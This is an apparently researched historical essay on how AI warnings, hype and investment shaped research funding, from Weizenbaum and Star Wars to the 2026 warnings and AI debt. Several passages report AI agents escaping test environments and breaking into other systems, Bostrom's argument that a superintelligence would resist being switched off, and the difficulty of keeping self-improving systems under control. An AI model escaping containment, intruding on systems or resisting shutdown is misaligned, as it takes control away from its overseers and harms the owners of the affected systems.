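AI researchers responded quickly to Joseph Weizenbaum's book. John McCarthy called it "moralistic and incoherent". Lederberg (1976), a Nobel Prize–winning geneticist who had helped create the DENDRAL program, sent a review to the *New York Times* and shared the text with McCarthy. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) was friendlier. Buchanan had also worked on DENDRAL, but he thought even readers who were not alarmed could benefit from the challenge to their moral standards.

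DARPA's speech program ended in 1976, the year Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* appeared. The agency had planned a five-year program from the start, and its officials later gave reasons other than the book for not renewing it. Weizenbaum influenced how people teach and write about computer ethics, but there is no good evidence that he changed a funding decision.

### Computers and nuclear defense

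In November 1979 a training tape caused American air defense computers to show a large Soviet missile attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced more false warnings. The next year, computer scientists at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto began the discussions that led to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that campaigned against relying on computers in nuclear war. President Reagan gave them something larger to oppose in March 1983, when he proposed the missile defense system that newspapers called "Star Wars".

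The most widely reported protest came from David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned from the program's computing panel in June 1985. He argued that nobody could trust the software because programmers could not know what a real attack would look like, test the system under realistic conditions or repair it during a battle that lasted minutes. Wiener had made a similar point in 1960, when he wrote that nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity before it provided enough experience to train a machine.

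Parnas was alarmed because he expected the program's computers to be unreliable, while its supporters expected them to be very capable. His view was based on long experience of how software fails. In December 1985 the panel he had left concluded that the software was feasible, but only if designers planned the whole system around it. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that the system might well fail catastrophically in its first wartime use. The protest affected the official technical debate much more clearly than it affected the program's annual spending, which more than doubled between 1985 and 1987.

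### Thirty years of the New York Times

"Space weapons" was among the terms most closely associated with AI in the *New York Times* in the late 1980s. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined all of the more than 3 million articles the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated how relevant to AI and how optimistic each paragraph was, and marked any hopes or concerns from a list that it expressed.

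Coverage of AI fell after 1987 to a low in 1995, then rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988. The share of AI articles that included fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015.

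The increase in fear started from a small base, as the workers marked loss of control only 231 times in thirty years. A paragraph counted if just one of the three workers saw the concern in it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about 19 percent had been marked wrongly. At that rate, about 44 of the 231 would also be wrong. The trend may still be real, because such mistakes probably occurred throughout the period, but the exact multiple is less reliable.

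Press coverage of AI began to rise five years before the famous warnings of 2014. Fast and Horvitz do not know why, but they note that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where scientists had discussed the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had helped organize the meeting, so he was studying coverage he had helped create.

### From Bostrom's book to the first safety grants

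In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. In August Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he called AI "our biggest existential threat". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Newspapers around the world reported these remarks.

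In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants to study how to keep AI safe and beneficial. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them, some of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

Bostrom's book probably contributed to Musk's gift, since Musk praised it in public and then paid for research on the problem it described. But he had told CNBC in June 2014, before the book came out, that he invested in AI companies partly to watch a possibly dangerous technology. He was also an adviser to the institute and an early investor in DeepMind, whose founders took such risks seriously. The headlines about Musk could hardly have persuaded him to give. They may have encouraged researchers to apply or other donors to give, but that is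 much harder to show.

Wiener had published the central argument in 1960 and attracted plenty of attention, but no comparable donor. By 2014 neural networks were improving quickly, and a few very rich people knew the researchers who were worried about the technology. Those two differences explain the funding better than publicity does.

### Open letters and government institutes

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company stopped. In a one-sentence statement on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

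In this case, officials are on record citing a public warning. On June 12 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told reporters that the alarm was loudest among AI's own developers and that the world must take it seriously. In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in his speech announcing an AI safety institute.

But Sunak's government had already promised £100 million in April for the taskforce that became the institute, and the taskforce's original aims included building up Britain's own AI industry. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement appeared. Public warnings therefore can't explain the original budget, but they may have helped turn the taskforce toward safety. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair it, an investor who had called for the AI race to slow down in the *Financial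 Times* two months before.

The United States announced its own institute in November 2023. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. An institute created partly because of one fear can continue after that fear fades and work on other risks.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics object that stories about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its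 benefits. All participants then said how much various risks worried them.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People in every group worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and argues that people who worry about one danger usually worry about others too.

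The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect the worries people report. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a legislature's time is limited in a way that worry is not. If a committee spends its only hearing of the month on extinction, it can't use that hearing to discuss biased hiring software. Testing whether the objection holds in politics would require records of hearings, grants and staff.

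Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, the warnings probably led to funding and institutes by persuading a few donors and officials rather than by mobilizing voters.

### Do such stories serve companies?

The Wire Science asks why the people who build and profit from AI are the ones warning that it could destroy civilization. One reason it gives is that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than repairing the harm their products already do. Critics add that calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also makes it sound valuable, and that strict licensing would keep out smaller competitors. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that he favored licensing,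 the company was also lobbying to soften the European Union's AI law.

Companies do use forecasts of powerful AI to raise capital, so it is reasonable to suspect their motives. But this does not explain the warnings of people with nothing to sell. Wiener turned down industrial work, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. A claim is also not false just because a company benefits from it. Feigenbaum profited from American fear of Japan in the 1980s, but the outcome of the Japanese project, not his profit, discredited his forecast.

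Companies' behavior is better evidence of what they want than their statements. If executives wanted heavy regulation to exclude rivals, they should have welcomed binding safety laws, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024. This counts against the theory that they wanted strict rules, but it fits the complaint that warning about AI commits companies to very little.

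### The warnings of late 2026

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on AI as an alien kind of mind. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), he admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems (*OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报*, 2026). Two days later, the American news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* summarized the Axios story, and another Chinese outlet had reprinted the summary by September 10, according to a translation in Cowhig (2026), *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

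Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) presents this as a hasty reaction to alarming headlines, including one about a former Anthropic employee on CNN. The order of events fits this account, but Amodei could learn his researchers' views directly and also had their test results.

In mid-November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning of signs that advanced models were already escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay did not call for a slowdown, and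 some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

American warnings had reached Chinese readers two months earlier, so they may have influenced the essay, but they did not start official concern in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers there had already been preparing for some of the same risks. The first version of China's AI safety framework mentioned uncontrollable AI in 2024.

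Officials in 2026 had incidents as well as forecasts to consider. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes recent cases in which AI agents left their testing environments and broke into other systems. Such incidents directly support the first part of *Qiushi*'s warning but only indirectly support the second, since escaping a test does not show that a program can improve itself without limit or defeat human efforts to stop it.

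Guterres issued his own call on November 23, asking countries at an AI safety summit in Barbados to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework could start with agreed safety measures and a system of testing, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. The next day he told the Security Council about dangers that don't depend on any forecast about superhuman machines. He said AI was already helping to choose targets in war and spreading falsehoods, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

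In 2023 Guterres cited the developers' alarm. By 2026 he could also refer governments to the UN's own scientific panel on AI, which he said gives every country the same evidence. But he still asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, many of which only the companies that build the systems can report.

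## Promises, investors and research priorities since 2012

Since 2012 most of the money for AI research has come from technology companies and their investors rather than from government agencies. These companies no longer need a newspaper to reach investors or the public. In 1954 IBM relied on reporters to copy its press release about machine translation, whereas OpenAI posts essays on its own website and announces its goals in livestreams. In one such essay, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI complained that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search.

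### The first buyers of deep learning

Hinton and two of his students won the ImageNet contest in the fall of 2012. On November 24 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In December the three researchers auctioned their new company, which had no products, from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu bid by email. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and sold to Google.

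The story probably had little effect on the auction price, although it appeared before the bidding. Baidu had already offered the group $12 million, and all four bidders employed people who worked on neural networks and could judge the contest results themselves. In January 2014, Google reportedly paid about $650 million for DeepMind. Few members of the public had heard of the company, but its researchers had a program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. In both cases the result came first, and the buyers understood it without help from the press.

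### AlphaGo, South Korea and China

Governments learned about deep learning through more public events. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one in Seoul. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced it would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said that thanks to the "AlphaGo shock", the country had learned the importance of AI before it was too late.

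South Korea's decision to fund AI after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul is one of the clearest cases of a public event prompting a government to spend money on the field. The decision followed immediately, and the head of government cited the match as a reason. For a rough comparison, DeepMind had reported in *Nature* in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, and no government responded to that article with a spending program. Lee was a much stronger player, however, so the match in Seoul added some technical evidence. Part of the Korean plan was also reportedly already in preparation, in which case the match hastened it.

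It is less clear how much AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol influenced policy in China. In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. But the State Council had already made AI a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before the match. And when AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, the authorities stopped live broadcasts of the games, which suggests they did not need public excitement to justify a plan. The match against Lee probably helped advisers who already wanted a national AI plan to get a more ambitious one.

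### National strategies

Many other governments soon published AI strategies. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared those of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments presented AI as an inevitable and enormous change, then fitted it into a familiar story about their own country. They consider the strategies performative because, unlike a newspaper, a government can back its vision with money and rules.

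Their argument is good on how officials describe AI, but they studied the wording of the strategies, not the budgets that followed. France promised €1.5 billion in 2018 and Germany €3 billion, whereas President Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI told agencies to prioritize it but provided no new money. These governments used similar language about an inevitable future but made very different commitments, so the language cannot explain how much each one committed.

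### OpenAI before and after ChatGPT

When OpenAI's founders announced their nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, they said that its backers had committed $1 billion. Emails that the company published in 2024 show that Elon Musk had advised them to name a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and had offered to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI later reported that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Although most of the money never came, the announced figure may have helped the founders hire researchers away from much richer companies.

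Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI wanted, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had explained one reason for the deal in an email to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates a month earlier, which became public during the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had been dismissive while OpenAI and DeepMind competed over the most impressive "game-playing stunt". He changed his mind when rivals built language models that Microsoft could not easily copy, and he became "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google.

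Scott was close to the decision and wrote his email privately before it was made. Such evidence is missing for most earlier decisions. The email is evidence against publicity as the main cause, because Scott was persuaded by his own engineers' trouble in matching a rival, not by the games that had made both laboratories famous.

Much of the investment also came before ChatGPT became famous. Microsoft was already negotiating a further investment in October 2022, before OpenAI released the chatbot on November 30. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, executives had called it a "low key research preview", a simple way to converse with a model OpenAI already had. In January 2023 Microsoft confirmed the new investment, reportedly $10 billion. ChatGPT's success may have increased the amount.

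The publicity had more effect on competitors. Haigh notes that OpenAI and Google both changed their plans to put chatbots at the center of their products. In February 2023 Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day, after reporters noticed that its new chatbot, Bard, had made a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement. Shareholders were evidently following press coverage of chatbots closely. But users could test ChatGPT with any question they liked, unlike the reporters at IBM in 1954, who saw only sentences the organizers had chosen.

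The computer industry usually invents new names for old ideas, but it gave a new technology an old name when it went back to "artificial intelligence". Haigh thinks companies did this because films and novels had made artificial intelligence familiar to everyone, while "large language model" sounded technical. He suggests that people warned that large language models will kill us all would ask how that could happen.

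### Language models take over the conferences

Senator measured the change in research by counting papers at the main American AI conference, AAAI, whose titles included "Large Language Model" or "LLM". He found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The conference accepted about 2,300 papers for its main program in 2024 and 3,000 in 2025, so their share rose from roughly 3 percent to 9 percent. At the first AAAI conference, in 1980, eight titles contained the word "expert".

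The timing of the rise fits well with an effect of ChatGPT. Researchers submitted papers for the 2023 conference in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and papers for the 2024 conference in the summer of 2023, after it. But between those deadlines they also gained new tools, which could have led to more papers even without press coverage. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Some of the rise also reflects a change in vocabulary, since many earlier papers used "pre-trained language model" for similar systems.

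### How British researchers used the hype

Between 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Vassilis Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain about why they chose their research subjects. Most of them were connected with a robotics center that two universities shared.

Several researchers described fitting their proposals to the fashion. A construction engineer said that reviewers would reject a plan to use "traditional machine learning" because it did not promise AI. An oceanographer welcomed the enthusiasm for machine learning because it helped to pay for basic work on underwater robots that companies would have thought too far-fetched. Another researcher admitted to taking money for one project and spending it on another, and said this was easy because the funder handed over the whole grant and did not check on the work afterwards. If many people do this, hype has changed laboratory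 work less than lists of grants suggest.

In some cases the exaggeration started with the reviewers. One roboticist told Galanos about a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. Colleagues had warned the psychologist not to promise speech recognition, which at the time worked badly on children's voices. But the social scientists reviewing proposals for his university's internal competition would not approve his without it. They were further from the technology than his colleagues and more confident in it, as the certainty trough would predict.

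Other interviewees resisted the pressure to exaggerate. The owner of a robot company preferred to build robotic tables and chairs, because people expect a humanoid robot to make tea and are disappointed when it can't, but expect nothing of a table. A specialist in conversational AI said that reviewers for Britain's engineering research council would object if she oversold her work. She found it harder to please the European Research Council, which wanted visionary proposals. The pressure to exaggerate therefore depended on the funder and did not come only from the press.

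In 2013 David Willetts, then Britain's science minister, published a report on eight technologies that deserved more public investment, including robotics and autonomous systems. One interviewee said the list had only seven until a senior colleague happened to sit next to Willetts on a train from Edinburgh to London and persuaded him to add robotics and AI. If the story is true, that conversation did more for British robotics than any headline of the time. But the interviewee was not on the train, and Willetts gave other reasons in his report, such as British strength in the field and its commercial prospects.

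### Artificial general intelligence as a promise

The most ambitious promise of the current boom is *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. At the White House in January 2025, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank told President Trump to expect it "very, very soon", according to Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Son was there for the launch of Stargate, a plan to build data centers for OpenAI.

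Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term "AGI" makes it harder to choose good goals. People who use it seem to agree on what they are trying to build, but their definitions differ widely. They describe a "goal lottery", in which money, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt goals with little scientific or social merit. Their example is OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This definition suits investors, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see no reason why economic value should come first in science. They would replace AGI with many specific goals and have more kinds of people choose them.

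In a survey by the organization behind the AAAI conference, 77 percent of respondents preferred working on AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. But the companies with the largest computers have chosen to pursue AGI anyway, and their investors can fund that work without researchers' agreement.

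The paper is right that the term "AGI" is vague, and the vagueness has already caused practical trouble. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on when OpenAI reached AGI, so in October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement that it had done so. The case against ambitious goals is weaker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the long neglect of neural networks as a mistake, and Hinton worked on them for decades when most of the field saw little merit in the idea. A community that funded only well-justified goals might have stopped him, though they could reply that they want several approaches supported at once.

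### A promise with two dates

OpenAI has set deadlines for two of its goals, though not for AGI. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information wrote that the most striking thing about the forecast was its precision. Altman also warned that the company might fail completely.

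Bellan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* that OpenAI finished becoming a public benefit corporation on the day it announced these goals. The new structure made it easier to raise money, so the announcement was well timed to interest investors, though the timing does not show that they were the reason for it. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review found OpenAI had reorganized its research around the goals.

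OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first goal. *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were doing 3.1 days of work, measured by running time, for every day of human labor in the research organization. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. The agents succeeded more often than in January, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

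These figures fit OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction. They would fit a stricter one less well, and OpenAI was free to choose which to use. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI assessed its own work, from choosing the target to announcing the result. In the promise–requirement cycle of the 1960s, a government agency held the laboratory to its promise, and the CIA could stop paying Georgetown when people had to correct its translations. OpenAI both made the promise and decided whether it had kept it. Investors can still refuse to pay, but they will probably consider revenue before they consider how OpenAI defined an intern.

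The second goal will be harder to meet by choosing a convenient definition. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, but in September OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI does not yet know how to reach full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while keeping the systems under control, and it promised to slow down or stop if the risk became unacceptable. The programmer Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI".

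A company that has paid for thousands of processors has a strong reason to keep them busy, which makes slowing down harder. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power that the affected research used on such models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers promptly moved to other models, which took up about 85 percent of the computing power Astra had lost.

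### The debt behind the boom

Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, according to an estimate that Senator cites. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than 80 times the roughly $1 billion that went into expert systems in 1985, although the newer figure covers all of AI and includes takeovers.

Since then the companies have borrowed much more. The Bank of England expects the *hyperscalers*, the companies with the largest data centers, to issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also estimated the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)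 explains that this includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment as well as existing debt. In *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, Faisal (2026) notes that the estimate is not a forecast of losses and names the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

In its report of November 26, 2026, the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a simple case of circular financing, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The laboratory has its chips and the chip maker has $10 billion in sales, but no customer other than the laboratory has paid for anything. If other customers never appear, the investment and the sales will both suffer, as will anyone who lent money relying on them.

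The Bank of England found that share prices still looked high by some measures, even after large falls, and depended heavily on whether AI would bring the profits investors expected, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). Expectations about AI had become a concern for a central bank, which also has to consider lenders with no interest in the technology.

### Critics and results

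Haigh doubted that the technology would justify the money. In his early 2025 column, he tested ChatGPT on a puzzle in which a game show contestant can improve the odds of winning a car by switching doors. ChatGPT answered the standard version correctly. He then wrote six variations, each changing a word or two so that switching no longer helped. ChatGPT still advised switching every time, even when the host had already revealed the car. Haigh concluded that language models excel at faking intelligence and are unlikely to be the best basis for real intelligence.

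His test was fair to the models of 2024, but his conclusion has held up poorly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's language model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so fluent prose cannot fake a proof. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result far exceeds what Simon and Newell had in mind when they forecast that a computer would produce an important theorem, though it came 59 years after their deadline.

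In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly its abilities improve, because people and organizations change slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years after the first power stations opened, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. The proof does not refute this criticism. Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as someone has checked it, but a hospital that buys an AI system has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

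Two figures in Senator's paper suggest that such delays are real. By 2024, 78 percent of organizations were using AI for at least one purpose, yet a group at MIT found that 95 percent of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. The failure rate is less bad than it sounds, because the group looked for a measurable effect on profits, which many useful tools do not show in their first months. Both figures are also old by the standards of this technology. Delays still matter to lenders, however, because they need profits by a certain date.

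### How a sound technology can be a bad investment

The date matters. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6 percent interest to build a data center whose chips will last five years. To repay the loan in equal installments over those five years, it must pay about $2.4 billion a year, or $11.9 billion in all. It expects to earn $3 billion a year after running costs, which would leave it with $3.1 billion once the loan is repaid.

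The technology then works as promised, but customers take two years longer than expected to reorganize their businesses around it. The company earns $1 billion in each of the first two years and $3 billion in each of the other three. The total of $11 billion is not enough to repay the loan in full, and the company will probably run out of cash in the first year. Competition can also leave a company unable to repay its loan if several companies build data centers for the same customers and have to cut their prices.

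Haigh gives two historical examples. Railroads transformed the United States in the nineteenth century, but eager European investors paid for far too many of them, and J. P. Morgan later bought up struggling lines cheaply. In March 2000 Cisco, which made equipment for the internet, briefly became the world's most valuable company. Its sales and profits later grew well beyond their 2000 levels, but its shares did not return to their old peak until December 2025. Haigh writes that AI investors "will surely be disappointed" even if the technology lives up to the hype. The risk is real, but "surely" is too strong, since patient investors who bought Amazon shares at the height of the dot-com bubble did very well.

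Senator describes three ways in which a boom can end. One is disillusionment, in which people discover that their expectations were unrealistic and stop paying, as they did with expert systems. Another is realism, in which the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. The third is explosion, in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet did. He hoped for realism and thought it most likely.

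The results of 2026 make explosion look much more plausible than it did when he wrote. But his scheme assumes that a technology and its investors share the same fate, and they may not. The internet changed the world, yet the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002. This matters for research because so much of it now depends on the same investors. DARPA's officials could protect a project they believed in as long as Congress funded them, whereas a laboratory that relies on borrowed money might have to dismiss its researchers even when their work is going well.
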